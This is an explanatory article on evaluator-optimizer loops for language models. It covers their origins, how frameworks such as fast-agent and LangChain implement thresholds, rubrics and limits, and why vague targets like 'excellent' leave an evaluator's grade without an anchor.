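# Evaluator-optimizer loops with vague quality targets

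## Generator, evaluator and the loop between them

An evaluator-optimizer loop is a way to improve a large language model's output by revising it over several drafts. One request to a model produces work such as a program or a translation. A second request grades the work and lists its faults. If the grade is too low, the first model revises the work, and the cycle repeats until the grade is high enough or the loop reaches a limit on attempts. The AI company Anthropic named the pattern in December 2024, and software frameworks now include it as a ready-made component.

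### Calls, agents and judges

A large language model is a program, trained on a great deal of text, that continues whatever text it receives. A call is one exchange in which another program sends the model text (the prompt) and gets text back. The model retains nothing between calls, so if the second call is to take account of the first, the surrounding program has to include the first call's output in the second prompt. The prompt has to fit in the context window, which is the most text the model can take in at once. A loop that keeps adding drafts and comments to the prompt will eventually reach this limit.

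Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, sorts systems built from such calls into workflows and agents. In a workflow, prewritten code fixes the order of the calls. In an agent, the model chooses its own next step and tools, such as web search or code execution. The evaluator-optimizer loop is a workflow because its code runs grading after writing. The distinction is less clear in practice, since an agent with tools can serve as the generator or the evaluator. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026) compares this arrangement to an assembly line, where the layout fixes the order of the stations but the worker at each one still makes decisions.

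A model used as a judge grades a piece of work instead of producing one. The prompt contains the work, usually the task it answers, and some criteria, and the model replies with a score or a verdict. Solace's *Evaluators*, the documentation of a commercial agent platform, distinguishes such judges from heuristic evaluators, which score by fixed rules. A fixed rule can check that a function returns 42, but it is little help in deciding whether the function's variable names make sense, so people use a model for questions like that.

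### One turn of the loop

The generator is the model call that writes and revises the work. The evaluator, also commonly called the judge, critic or grader, is the call that grades it. A round is one evaluation plus the revision that follows. The threshold is the grade at which the loop accepts the work, as distinct from the quality target, which is the standard the user has in mind. Anthropic's definition requires two calls but not two different models, so the same model can answer both.

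Anthropic's *Evaluator optimizer*, a sample program dated 19 December 2024, shows how simple the loop can be. The generator receives the task and returns its thoughts and a solution. The evaluator receives the task and the solution, without the thoughts, and returns feedback and a verdict of PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL. On PASS, the program returns the solution and stops. On either of the other verdicts, it calls the generator again with a new prompt that includes every earlier attempt and the latest feedback. The sample has no cap on rounds, so it would run indefinitely if the evaluator never returned PASS. In its 2026 guide, Anthropic tells developers to set a cap.

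The demonstration task is to write a stack, a simple data structure, that can add an item, remove the latest item and report the smallest, each in constant time. The first attempt did this, and the evaluator rated the core algorithm correct and efficient. It still returned NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT because its prompt allowed a PASS only when it had no further suggestions. It suggested raising exceptions when the stack is empty, adding more type hints and documentation, and handling some invalid input. The second attempt made all of these changes, including a check that rejects anything other than an integer, although the task did not specify that the values would be integers. The revised class rejects decimal numbers that the first version would have stored, so whether it is an improvement depends on what the user wanted the stack for.

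"Optimizer" is a slightly odd word for what is mostly a rewriter. Anthropic's guide does not explain the term, but researchers were already using it this way. In mathematics, to optimize is to search for the input that gives a function its highest or lowest value, often by improving a candidate step by step. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023) used a language model as the search procedure. The prompt described the problem in ordinary words and listed earlier solutions with their scores. The model then proposed new solutions, which were scored and added to the next prompt. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025) credits that work with establishing the approach, and *Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) uses "LLM optimizer" for the model that makes the updates in a feedback loop.

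The name "evaluator-optimizer" can be read as a quite precise description of the loop, in which the optimizer tries to raise the evaluator's grade. The user's quality target affects the loop only to the extent that the grade reflects it.

### From Self-Refine to a named pattern

The idea is older than the name. Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had a single model write, criticise and rewrite, with no extra training. Call the model M, the task x, and the three prompts G (generate), F (give feedback) and R (refine). The procedure is then:

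y₀ = M(G, x)

fₜ = M(F, x, yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(R, x, y₀, f₀, …, yₜ, fₜ)

The first line produces a draft, the second produces feedback on the current draft, and the third produces the next draft from all previous drafts and feedback. The loop ends after a set number of steps (at most four in the experiments) or when the feedback includes a stop signal. The feedback prompt included worked examples to steer the model towards comments that identify a specific fault and propose a specific action. In one illustration, the draft adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. The feedback is that this is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 could be used instead, and the next draft uses it.

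"Self-Refine: Iterative Refinement with Self-Feedback" presents its method as suited to tasks with several objectives and to tasks with "hard-to-define goals", such as making a program more readable. It uses both human raters and GPT-4 to judge the results, and reports that GPT-4's preferences matched the human ones at rates of 68% to 82% on three tasks. For readability, it uses GPT-4 to calculate the fraction of a program's variables that have appropriate names, which is a much narrower measure than readability as a whole.

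*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, splits the work differently. An Actor attempts the task, an Evaluator scores the attempt, and a Self-Reflection component turns the score into written advice, which goes into a memory that the Actor reads before its next try. The memory usually held only one to three notes, to stay within the context window. The Evaluator did not have to be a model. For quiz questions, it compared the answer with the correct one. For one set of household tasks in a text game, it could be a crude rule that called for reflection when the agent kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps. For programming, it ran up to six tests that the model had written. Developers still build on the design. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, implements it with a memory of three notes.

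The parts were all available by the spring of 2023. At the end of 2024, Anthropic's guide added a name, a two-role diagram and a place on a short list of patterns, alongside chains of prompts, routing and parallel calls. The programmer Simon Willison, reacting to the guide, thought that clear names made the patterns easier to reason about, and the names caught on. LastMile AI's *mcp-agent*, a framework for building agents, implements every pattern in the guide and describes this one as iterating until an evaluator approves the result.

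### What the loop is not

Several other techniques also spend extra computation to get a better answer, and people mix them up with this one.

The simplest way to retry is to send the same prompt again. Models choose their words partly at random, so a second answer may differ from the first, but the prompt contains no information about what went wrong. Shinn and colleagues tried plain retries on 100 questions from HotPotQA, a set that requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Later trials solved none of the questions that the baseline agents failed on the first trial. Accuracy rose when the agents wrote reflections between trials. The comparison slightly overstates the loop's benefit, because the evaluator in that experiment was an answer key, which someone asking for new code does not have.

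Another option is to generate several answers at once and keep the best. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026), which reviews workflows for building simulation models, classifies this as parallelisation and reserves the term "evaluator-optimizer loop" for cases where the generator sees its own earlier output and feedback on it. An evaluator may choose among parallel answers, but the faults it finds in one are not used to improve another. Madaan and colleagues tested whether their gains came merely from producing more text. They compared one refined output with four separate ChatGPT samples, and human raters preferred the refined output to all four.

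Many current models write out long reasoning before they reply, and often correct mistakes along the way. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) puts Self-Refine in the same broad family, as extra work at answering time with no new training. Unlike a correction made in the middle of a model's reasoning, the criticism in a loop is a separate call, so the surrounding program can read the grade, log it, compare it with a threshold, or swap in another evaluator.

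Training on rewards is less like the loop, although the two share vocabulary. In reinforcement learning, a score changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the change carries over to later tasks. The loop's feedback exists only as text in a prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't carry over to the next task unless the program saves it. Madaan and colleagues also note that a model trained with reinforcement learning doesn't receive feedback on a draft while it is still working on it. Shinn and colleagues call their method "verbal" reinforcement, which is best taken as an analogy.

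### When Anthropic recommends it

Anthropic's original guide recommends the loop when the evaluation criteria are clear and refinement brings measurable value. It gives two signs of a good fit: the model's output demonstrably improves when a human spells out feedback, and a model can provide that kind of feedback itself.

A developer can check for the first sign before building anything by writing comments on a draft, giving them to the model, and seeing whether the revision is better. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) describes a systematic version. People marked the passages they liked or disliked in a model's responses and gave reasons, and the same model then made targeted revisions that improved the responses. Madaan and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B, a weaker model of the time, and found that a better evaluator would not have helped, because even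 when they supplied correct feedback themselves, the model often repeated its old answer or generated an imaginary conversation.

A model that can improve its work when given feedback (the first sign) may still be unable to give that feedback itself (the second). Madaan and colleagues found this in mathematics. When ChatGPT reviewed its own solutions to school-level word problems, it said everything looked good in 94% of cases. Refinement therefore added only between zero and 0.2 percentage points, depending on the model. When an outside source revealed whether an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points, so the models could fix at least some of their mistakes once they knew about them. Current models are far better at mathematics, so these figures are out of date, but the two abilities are still separate and a developer has to check for both.

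Anthropic has become firmer over time about the remaining condition, clear criteria. The 2026 guide asks for measurable criteria that an AI evaluator can apply consistently, and advises against the loop when the criteria are too subjective for that. It also recommends using a deterministic tool instead where one exists, such as a linter (a program that checks code against style rules). Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a white paper for businesses, rules out the loop when criteria are "subjective or unclear".

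The company's own examples fit this advice poorly. The first use in the original guide is literary translation, where an evaluator may catch nuances that the translator missed. The 2026 guide suggests professional communications in which tone matters. Few people would call good literary style a measurable criterion. The company may think that a capable model can reliably recognise a flat sentence without a definition of flatness, and consistency is the nearest thing to a test that the 2026 guide offers. But an evaluator can be consistently wrong. Madaan and colleagues also built their loop for goals that are hard to define. The advice therefore rules out the pattern for the people it appeals to most, those who cannot say exactly what they want.

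### A connection pool with retries

fast-agent's *Evaluator-Optimizer*, the documentation page of another agent framework, contains an example that sits right on this line. The user's whole request is for a Python class that manages a connection pool "with automatic retry logic". Opening a connection to a database or a remote service takes time, so programs often keep a handful open and lend them out as needed. That stock is the pool. Retry logic means that when a connection fails, the class tries again instead of giving up at once.

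In the example, the generator is told to write clean, well-documented code in Python's standard style. The evaluator acts as a "code reviewer" and assesses the code under six headings: correctness, style, documentation, performance, error handling and test coverage. It must comment on specific lines, and the loop accepts the code when the overall rating reaches a chosen level, such as "good" or "excellent".

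Of the six headings, a linter could settle much of the one on style, but the others mostly name topics rather than clear criteria. The request doesn't specify how many connections the pool should hold, whether several threads will use it at once, or which failures should be retried. Retrying the wrong failure can do real damage. If a payment goes through but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, an automatic retry may charge the customer twice. Running the code will not easily expose such faults either. Shinn and colleagues note that it is hard to write tests with predictable results for functions that call outside services or involve concurrency, and a connection pool normally does both.

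An evaluator-optimizer loop will run even if nobody has decided what an excellent connection pool is. The evaluator still returns a rating, the generator revises the class to raise that rating, and the program eventually stops and returns the class. But if the criteria behind the rating were never clear, the user may not know how good the class is.

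## How agent frameworks run the loop

By March 2026, Anthropic counted sequential workflows, parallel workflows and evaluator-optimizer loops as three patterns that cover most uses of agents in production. A developer using a framework only has to supply instructions for the generator and the evaluator, a quality threshold and a limit on attempts. The framework's code handles the rest, including which draft the user gets when none meets the threshold.

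### How the program reads the grade

An evaluator writes text, and the program has to turn that text into a decision to stop or continue. In an example from the agent framework PraisonAI, the evaluator is told to answer "APPROVED" if the content is good and to give feedback otherwise. The program then looks for "approved" anywhere in the answer. This would also match "not approved" and "disapproved", so a negative review could end the loop.

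A structured reply avoids this problem. The developer defines a form with named fields and permitted values, and the model fills it in. In a sample workflow from Together AI, a company that hosts models, the form has one field for comments and another that accepts only PASS, NEEDS_IMPROVEMENT or FAIL, the same verdicts that Anthropic used in its stack example. The form in fast-agent has four fields:

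- `rating`: POOR, FAIR, GOOD or EXCELLENT
- `feedback`: comments in prose
- `needs_improvement`: true or false
- `focus_areas`: a list of things to work on

The documentation explains the four ratings by how much work remains: major improvements needed, several needed, minor ones possible, or none needed. It is hard to say what "none needed" could mean for a piece of code, but the scale lets a developer make the loop stricter by raising the threshold. With a single PASS, the developer would have to rewrite the evaluator's prompt.

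LastMile AI's mcp-agent has a similar workflow, which developers create with the helper function `create_evaluator_optimizer_llm`. The framework treats the finished loop as an "augmented LLM", its term for a model with tools, memory and structured replies. A program can therefore use a whole loop in place of a single model, for instance as one step in a longer chain.

### From the first draft to the returned draft

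In fast-agent, the threshold is a setting called `min_rating`, which is GOOD unless the developer changes it. The limit is `max_refinements`, which is 3 by default. The documented steps come to this:

```
draft = generator(request)
repeat:
    result = evaluator(request, draft)
    add draft and result to the record
    if result.rating >= min_rating:
        return draft
    if refinements so far = max_refinements:
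        return the best-rated draft in the record
    draft = generator(rating, feedback, focus_areas)
```

These steps don't use the `needs_improvement` field, although its name suggests that they should. The documentation's sample evaluation rates a cover letter GOOD but also sets `needs_improvement` to true and lists three things to work on. Under the default threshold, the loop accepts that letter based on its rating, without acting on the three suggestions.

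The fields can also disagree in the opposite direction, as when the threshold is EXCELLENT and the evaluator returns GOOD with `needs_improvement` set to false. By the documented rule, the generator must revise a draft that the evaluator marked as needing no improvement. A loop that also treated the flag as a signal to stop would return the draft even though it was below the threshold. The documentation doesn't cover this case, but a developer can test it in a few minutes by replacing the evaluator with a dummy that always returns this combination.

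The last resort, returning the best-rated draft, exists only because refinements are limited. The sample programs from Anthropic and Together AI keep going until a draft passes, so they never have to choose among rejected ones. Keeping the best draft is a sensible precaution, since a revision may be worse than the draft it replaced, but it relies on a coarse scale. If the threshold is EXCELLENT and three refinements fail to reach it, the four drafts share three possible ratings, so at least two must tie. If the tie is for first place, the ratings don't determine which draft to return, and fast-agent's documentation gives no rule for ties. Choosing the earliest tied draft would discard every later correction, while choosing the latest would keep any damage the later revisions caused.

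The framework returns a draft to the calling program whether or not the draft met the threshold. To find out whether it did, the program has to check `refinement_history`, where the framework keeps the rating and feedback for each attempt. A program that passes the returned text to a user without checking it could deliver a draft that the evaluator rated POOR four times.

### What the generator sees, and what a run costs

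Because a model retains nothing between calls, the framework has to control how much of the past goes into each new prompt. fast-agent offers two modes. With history on, the generator receives the whole conversation so far, along with an instruction to improve its previous response, the iteration number, the rating, the comments and the focus areas. With history off, the prompt includes the full text of the previous draft, since the generator would otherwise have nothing to revise.

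The difference matters from the second refinement on. Suppose the first review of the connection pool lists a missing timeout, and the generator adds one. With history on, the generator still receives that complaint when it makes the next revision. With history off, it receives only the current class and a new list of complaints, with no record of why the timeout is there.

The documented history modes apply to the generator, but an evaluator can need history too. In the cover-letter example, one of the evaluator's seven criteria is whether the response has addressed previous feedback, which the evaluator can judge only if its prompt includes that feedback.

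Developers can also add a standing `refinement_instruction`. The example for academic writing tells the generator to strengthen the thesis, evidence, tone, flow and critical analysis in every refinement. The generator therefore takes direction from both this instruction and the evaluator. If the evaluator criticizes only the citations, the generator still has instructions to change the argument and the tone.

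The first draft and its evaluation take two calls, and each refinement takes two more, so a run with *n* refinements makes at most 2(*n* + 1) calls. The default of three refinements gives a maximum of eight. The documentation describes each refinement as doubling the calls, but its own arithmetic adds two per refinement, so five refinements make at most 12 calls, not 64.

That formula counts each turn of an agent as one call. An agent that uses tools makes more, because each tool's result has to go back to the model in another call. When history is on, the amount of text also grows faster than the number of calls. The first refinement prompt contains one draft and its review, and each later prompt adds another pair. Over *n* refinements the generator reads *n*(*n* + 1)/2 pairs, compared with *n* when history is off. For five refinements that is 15 pairs instead of five, though many providers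 charge less for text that repeats from one prompt to the next. fast-agent recommends three to five refinements to balance quality and cost.

### The connection pool, round by round

In the documentation's version of the connection-pool task, the threshold is GOOD and the limit is four refinements, so a run could take ten calls. The run below is an invented example with a threshold of EXCELLENT.

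| Draft | What the generator wrote | Rating | Focus areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A class that keeps up to ten connections in a list and tries three times to open each one | FAIR | Two threads can take the same connection; methods have no documentation |
| 2 | The same class with a lock, so that only one thread at a time can take a connection, and with documentation | GOOD | Add type hints; also retry queries that fail partway |
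| 3 | The same class with type hints and with retries for failed queries | EXCELLENT | None |

The run takes two rounds and ends at the third evaluation, after six calls. Every step works as designed. The evaluator names specific faults, the generator fixes them, and the ratings rise.

Whether draft 3 is better than draft 2 depends on what the queries do. Draft 2 retries only the opening of a connection, which is usually harmless. Draft 3 also retries queries, which risks a double charge if any of them records a payment. With the documentation's threshold of GOOD, the loop would have stopped at draft 2. In this made-up case, the stricter setting led to a riskier class because the evaluator had to suggest an addition without any information about what the user's queries were for.

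The evaluator in the documentation's example is supposed to review correctness, performance and test coverage, but it has no tools, so it has to judge all three by reading. The generator does have access to the file system. If it saved the class to a file and replied with only a short summary, the evaluator couldn't open that file.

The cover-letter example uses two OpenAI models, a small one to write and another to evaluate, while the research-report example uses Claude Sonnet for both jobs.

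### Rubrics in place of a single rating

Two designs from 2026 replace the overall rating with a rubric that the developer writes. The loop stops when the work meets every criterion.

Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes an evaluator-optimizer loop in Claude Managed Agents, the company's service for running agents. The developer sends a description of the result, a rubric and, optionally, a limit on iterations, which is 3 by default and 20 at most. The agent starts work immediately and saves its output as files. The service then sets up a grader, which scores the output on each criterion separately and explains which criteria passed and which failed. The agent gets that explanation as feedback for its next attempt.

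The grader works in its own context window, with the stated purpose of keeping the agent's implementation choices from influencing the grade. An agent that has spent an hour building a connection pool has recorded many reasons for its design, and a grader that reads them may come to accept them. A separate context keeps those reasons from the grader, but the grader may still be the same model as the agent. Anthropic does not specify which model does the grading or what tools it has. While the grader works, users see only a signal that it is running, not its reasoning, and then they see the result.

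The sample rubric is for a spreadsheet that estimates the value of the retailer Costco from its expected future cash flows. Some criteria leave little room for disagreement, such as projecting revenue for at least five years. Another requires the growth assumptions to be stated and "reasonable", and the grader still has to judge what is reasonable. How much a rubric reduces the grader's reliance on vague words depends on how the developer writes it.

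LangChain's *Grading rubrics* documents the other design, `RubricMiddleware`. LangChain makes software for building agents, and middleware is code that runs around an agent's steps. When the agent finishes, a separate grader reads the transcript and marks each criterion as passed or failed. For each failure, it also describes what is missing in a field called `gap`. The middleware adds these comments to the conversation and runs the agent again.

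Anthropic's grader doesn't see the agent's working context, while LangChain's grader reads the agent's transcript. A transcript can contain useful evidence, such as the output of a test the agent ran, but it can also contain the agent's arguments for its choices.

With `RubricMiddleware`, the developer has to specify the grader's model. LangChain expects this model will often be smaller or cheaper than the agent's. In most of LangChain's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 grades the work of a larger Claude model or of a model from another company, but in its longer coding example, the same model writes and grades the code.

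The possible results of an evaluation are nearly the same in the two designs:

| Result | Claude outcomes | `RubricMiddleware` |
|---|---|---|
| `satisfied` | The work meets the rubric, and the session goes idle | Every criterion passes, and the run ends |
| `needs_revision` | The agent starts another iteration | At least one criterion fails, and the agent runs again |
| `max_iterations_reached` | The agent takes one more turn to acknowledge the result, with no further grading | The run ends with the latest work |
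| `failed` | The rubric does not apply to the work, for example because it contradicts the description | The grader finds the rubric malformed or impossible to apply |
| `interrupted` | Someone has interrupted the session | Not used |
| `grader_error` | Not used | The grader itself has broken down, for example because a request timed out |

In both of these designs, `failed` means the rubric was judged faulty, and it ends the loop. It is easy to confuse with FAIL in Anthropic's 2024 sample program, which meant the work wasn't good enough and sent it back for another try.

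The limits aren't directly comparable because fast-agent counts refinements and LangChain counts evaluations. A limit of three allows three refinements and four evaluations in fast-agent, but only two refinements and three evaluations in LangChain. However, LangChain's announcement of the feature, *Introducing Rubrics* (Seshadri and Runkle, 2026), describes the setting as the number of times the agent can fix its work and have it graded again, which would allow one more refinement.

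A rubric also gives the program no easy way to pick the best draft. Suppose one version of the connection pool passes the criterion on thread safety and fails the one on documentation, and the next version does the reverse. The rubric doesn't rank either version higher, and counting passed criteria would treat thread safety and documentation as equally important. Neither company describes a fallback to an earlier version, so if a late revision breaks something and the attempts run out, the program is left with the broken version.

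Frameworks differ in how clearly they report that the attempts ran out. The Claude service reports `max_iterations_reached` as the result of the last evaluation. In `RubricMiddleware`, a developer can supply a function that receives the result of every evaluation, but at the limit that function still receives `needs_revision`. The final status is in an internal variable, `_rubric_status`. LangChain's coding example checks neither and prints the agent's last message regardless of the grader's result. It would also print an ungraded draft if the grader's request timed out.

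The Claude service requires a rubric, but `RubricMiddleware` skips grading when the caller leaves it out. If the program saves the conversation, an old rubric stays in force until the caller supplies a new one, so the answer to the user's next request could be graded against a rubric written for a connection pool.

### Evaluators that run the code

All of the evaluators so far can judge output by reading it. An executable check is a test, compiler, linter or benchmark whose verdict comes from running something. A single loop can use both kinds of evaluator.

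In LangChain's coding example, the task is to write a function, `find_duplicates`, that returns the items that occur more than once in a list. The developer gives the grader a tool that runs the function on four inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. In a run that Seshadri and Runkle report, the first attempt looked correct but crashed on a test in which the list contained other lists. Python can't store lists in some of the data structures normally used to find duplicates. A reader could easily have missed the fault, since the function works on ordinary numbers and text. The grader named the failing test and explained the crash, and the second attempt passed every test.

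Even so, the program acts on the grader's verdict rather than directly on the test result. The grader is a model with a test tool, and it has to call the tool, copy the code into the request correctly, read the result and fill in a verdict. A mistake at any of these steps could make the verdict wrong. A developer who wants the tests to decide can have the program run them directly and continue until they all pass. The programming loop that Shinn and colleagues built was closer to this.

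An executable check normally gives the same result each time it runs on the same code, while a model may grade the same draft differently on two occasions. The check's result also doesn't depend on how confident the comments in the code sound. It can be much cheaper too, because running a few tests directly takes no model call. Consistent results are harder to get when testing a connection pool, but a stand-in server that refuses the first two connections and accepts the third would at least show whether the class retries.

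Tests and models also give different feedback. A test typically reports the input, the expected result and the actual one. A model can suggest why the results differ and comment on matters the tests leave out, such as naming. In Seshadri and Runkle's run, the test found the crash and the grader described its cause.

Running generated code is also riskier than reading it. The tool in LangChain's example runs the function inside the developer's own program, with no isolation or time limit. If the agent wrote an endless loop, the evaluator would hang, and any code it wrote to delete files would delete them when the evaluator ran it.

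A test is only as good as its expected output. The request for `find_duplicates` asks for the repeated items in the order in which they first appear. For the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 1, the natural answer is 1 and then 2, because 1 appears first. The test in LangChain's documentation expects 2 and then 1, the order in which the items first repeat. A function that followed the request as most people would read it would fail this test, and the grader would send it back to be changed to the wrong order.

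## What "excellent" can mean for generated code

The mistake in the `find_duplicates` test is easy to demonstrate because the request specifies an order. But the request for a connection pool includes almost no requirements to check a grade against. If a developer sets the threshold to EXCELLENT, the evaluator has to supply most of the standard itself, and very different standards could count as excellent.

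### A grade without an anchor

He, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Code to Courtroom*, reviewed 42 studies of model judges in software engineering, 27 of which dealt with generated code. They define judging as a function, which in plain words is:

judge(type, criteria, item, reference) → (result, explanation, feedback)

The evaluation type is whether the judge grades one item alone, compares two, or ranks several. The criteria are the aspects it assesses, such as correctness or readability. The judge can also use a reference, such as an implementation already known to work.

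In this scheme "excellent" is a possible result, not a criterion, so setting it as the threshold changes which results the program accepts but doesn't give the evaluator anything more to look for. The evaluator also needs an anchor, meaning a description or sample of work that earns a given grade. For this reason, exam boards often send markers scripts that senior examiners have already graded. A judge comparing two programs can manage without an anchor because it can measure each program against the other, but the evaluator in a loop usually grades one draft alone.

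In fast-agent, each rating is explained only by the comment beside it, "Minor improvements possible" for GOOD and "No improvements needed" for EXCELLENT. Both comments can be true of the same draft. If the code for a connection pool has one slightly clumsy variable name, a better name is possible but not needed. The evaluator could therefore return either rating, and when the threshold is EXCELLENT, that choice determines whether the loop stops.

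The comment also defines an excellent draft as one that the evaluator sees no need to change, so the standard depends on how readily that evaluator finds fault.

A fussy evaluator never passes a draft, so a loop with a limit runs until it has used all its attempts. Almost any program could have another test or a fuller explanation, and fast-agent's example instructs its code reviewer to give specific feedback on individual lines, which encourages it to find something to criticize. Anthropic's stack example showed this on a small scale when the evaluator sent back a correct first draft because it still had suggestions.

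A lenient evaluator passes the first draft, so the loop ends after two calls and the record shows a first draft rated EXCELLENT. The record would look the same if the draft really were excellent. ChatGPT came close to being this lenient when it checked its own mathematics in a study by Madaan and colleagues.

When an evaluator approves all the code it grades, it can be hard to tell whether the evaluator is lenient or the code is good. *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025) had nine models grade a set of classes, and all nine rated every original class as readable. A separate readability classifier gave the same result, so the classes may have been readable. To detect a lenient evaluator, a developer has to give it some bad code too.

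The standard depends on the evaluator, so replacing the evaluator model can make the loop stricter or laxer even if the developer changes no other settings.

### Several qualities and no exchange rate

Even a well-anchored grade has to cover several qualities. The international standard ISO/IEC 25010 divides software quality into characteristics that include whether the software does its job, performance efficiency, security, maintainability, reliability, compatibility and usability. Sun, Ståhl and colleagues (2025), in *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code*, used the standard to sort 109 papers and found that researchers often treat "readability", "maintainability" and "code quality" as interchangeable, although readability isn't one of the standard's characteristics.

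People also differ about which qualities matter most. Security was the most common subject in those papers, at 33.6%, while readability accounted for 12.9%. In two workshops run by Sun and colleagues, participants from seven organisations prioritised maintainability and readability. Sun and colleagues suspect that researchers tend to study what existing tools can measure.

The six headings for fast-agent's code reviewer leave out security, although a connection pool often handles database passwords. They include test coverage, so the reviewer could mark the class down for lacking tests, even though neither the user's request nor the generator's instructions mention them.

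The headings have no weights either, so they don't determine how to trade one quality against another. Sun and colleagues tried to measure such trade-offs by taking 17 software problems that three models had all solved correctly and asking each model to redo its solutions with one quality in mind. In one case, GPT-4o's faster version cut the test run from 5.64 to 3.65 seconds but raised peak memory from 20.57 to 177.27 MB.

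The same model's low-memory version was both faster and used less memory than its "fast" version, taking only 3.41 seconds and 18.84 MB. All ten of GPT-4o's working "fast" solutions used between 168 and 223 MB, however much memory the originals had used. This suggests a common cause, possibly in the test set-up, rather than ten separate trade-offs between speed and memory.

Some solutions also stopped working. When the prompt asked for better security, only two of GPT-4o's 17 solutions still worked. However, many failures in this part of the experiment occurred because the tools couldn't apply the patches to the existing code. The results are a good reason to recheck everything after asking for one improvement, but they are weak evidence that the qualities have to conflict.

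### Two excellent connection pools

In a connection pool, some of the conflicts are real. Here is an invented short answer to the user's request:

```python
from contextlib import contextmanager
from queue import Queue

class ConnectionPool:
    """Keep some connections open and lend them out."""

    def __init__(self, connect, size=5, attempts=3):
        self._idle = Queue()
        for _ in range(size):
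            self._idle.put(self._open(connect, attempts))

    @staticmethod
    def _open(connect, attempts):
        for attempt in range(1, attempts + 1):
            try:
                return connect()
            except ConnectionError:
                if attempt == attempts:
                    raise

    @contextmanager
    def connection(self):
        conn = self._idle.get()
        try:
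            yield conn
        finally:
            self._idle.put(conn)
```

The class opens five connections at the start and tries up to three times to open each one. Python's `Queue` lets several threads borrow and return connections safely. A programmer can read the whole class in a minute or two.

The class also has gaps. If all five connections are in use, the next thread waits indefinitely. Broken connections go back into the pool. The class retries immediately, without giving the server time to recover, and it retries only after Python's built-in `ConnectionError`. Many database libraries raise their own errors, which this code wouldn't retry.

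Suppose a second version is about 200 lines long. It limits how long a thread can wait, tests each connection before lending it out and replaces dead ones. It waits longer after each failed attempt, lets the user list the errors worth retrying, keeps a log and closes everything on shutdown.

For a script that copies one table every night, the short version could well be excellent, provided the library raises the right error. The script has one thread, so nothing competes for connections, and if the database goes down, someone can rerun the script in the morning. With the long version, the owner would have to understand 200 lines and choose half a dozen settings, for little benefit.

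The short version could cause serious problems for a busy web service. If the database restarts, all five connections may die, and the pool will keep lending them out until someone restarts the service. The long version recovers by itself, but testing a connection before every loan usually means an extra message to the database and a short delay. Most teams running a service like this would gladly accept that.

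Simple arithmetic shows how much the missing weights matter. Let POOR to EXCELLENT be 1 to 4, and suppose the evaluator gives the short version 4 for readability and 2 for robustness, and the long version the reverse. If readability has weight *w* and robustness has the rest, the overall grades are:

short version: 4*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 2*w*

long version: 2*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 − 2*w*

If the two qualities have equal weight, both versions score 3, which is GOOD. The short version scores higher if readability has more weight, and the long one does if robustness has more. Either version can score 4 only if its weaker quality has zero weight. If the lowest grade decides the result instead, both versions are FAIR.

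All of these rules are reasonable, but fast-agent's example doesn't specify one. Its evaluator still has to return a single overall rating, and it could weigh the headings differently from one draft to the next.

Knowing the project would settle much of this, but two developers on the same web service might still disagree about whether the log is worth the extra lines, particularly if only one of them is on call at night.

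### What developers chose and what the judges chose

An evaluator might still guess correctly what a typical developer would want. Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, tested this using real choices developers had made between two models' answers to the same request. They showed 13 model judges the same pairs and asked them to predict each choice. The test covered about 500 choices in each of three settings: completions that appear while the developer types, edits to highlighted code, and programming questions in a chat.

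| Setting | Best judge, steady verdicts only | Best judge, all pairs | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 68.1% | 60.8% | 83.3% |
| Edits | 56.1% | 47.0% | 66.7% |
| Chat | 67.4% | 57.6% | 70.0% |

Guessing would get 50% of the steady verdicts right. That column overstates the judges' accuracy because it leaves out every pair on which a judge changed its answer when the two candidates swapped places. The best judge for chat by this measure, a specialised model called Atla Selene 1, was right on only 24.4% of all pairs. The last column shows how often the majority of a group of human annotators matched the original developer, and it is based on only 30 examples per setting.

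To find out where the judges went wrong, Mittal and colleagues listed qualities for each setting and had a model mark which answer in each pair was better on each quality. They then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and another to each judge's, and compared the weight each quality received.

For completions, the judges put too much weight on whether the code's logic worked and too little on whether the code was clear and explicit. They also undervalued clarity in edits. In chat, they favoured fuller explanations of the code, while developers cared more about details specific to their problem.

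One completion task was to count, for each day, how many previous days in a row had a share price no higher than that day's. One candidate handled the first day as a separate case, and the other let the general loop handle it. The developer chose the explicit version, but five of the eight judges with steady verdicts chose the compact one. In one editing task, the developer preferred more comments and less protection against errors, and the judge preferred the opposite. A judge that prefers more protection against errors would probably favour the long connection pool even for the nightly script.

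These judges were models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may predict developers' preferences better. But even a stronger model has no access to a preference that isn't in its prompt. The task was also easier in one respect than the evaluator's job in a loop, because comparing two answers doesn't require an anchor.

Conventional tools don't reliably identify the code that developers prefer either. Szych and Schwerk (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Code*, had three models write a program that builds an evolutionary tree from DNA sequences. They ran seven tests and scanned the code with SonarQube, a tool that checks programs against hundreds of fixed rules. SonarQube gave every program its top grade for security, reliability and maintainability. Of the programs that went to human reviewers, DeepSeek's passed five tests and Claude's passed two. Six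 of ten developers said they would rather work on Claude's program, and four chose DeepSeek's.

A six-to-four split is too close to establish a general preference, and the questionnaire concentrated on structure, comments and ease of use, not on whether the program gave correct results. Still, the result shows how much the meaning of "excellent" depends on the question asked. A developer taking over a program might reasonably prefer clear code with mistakes to more accurate code that is hard to change, but someone who only wants the tree would not.

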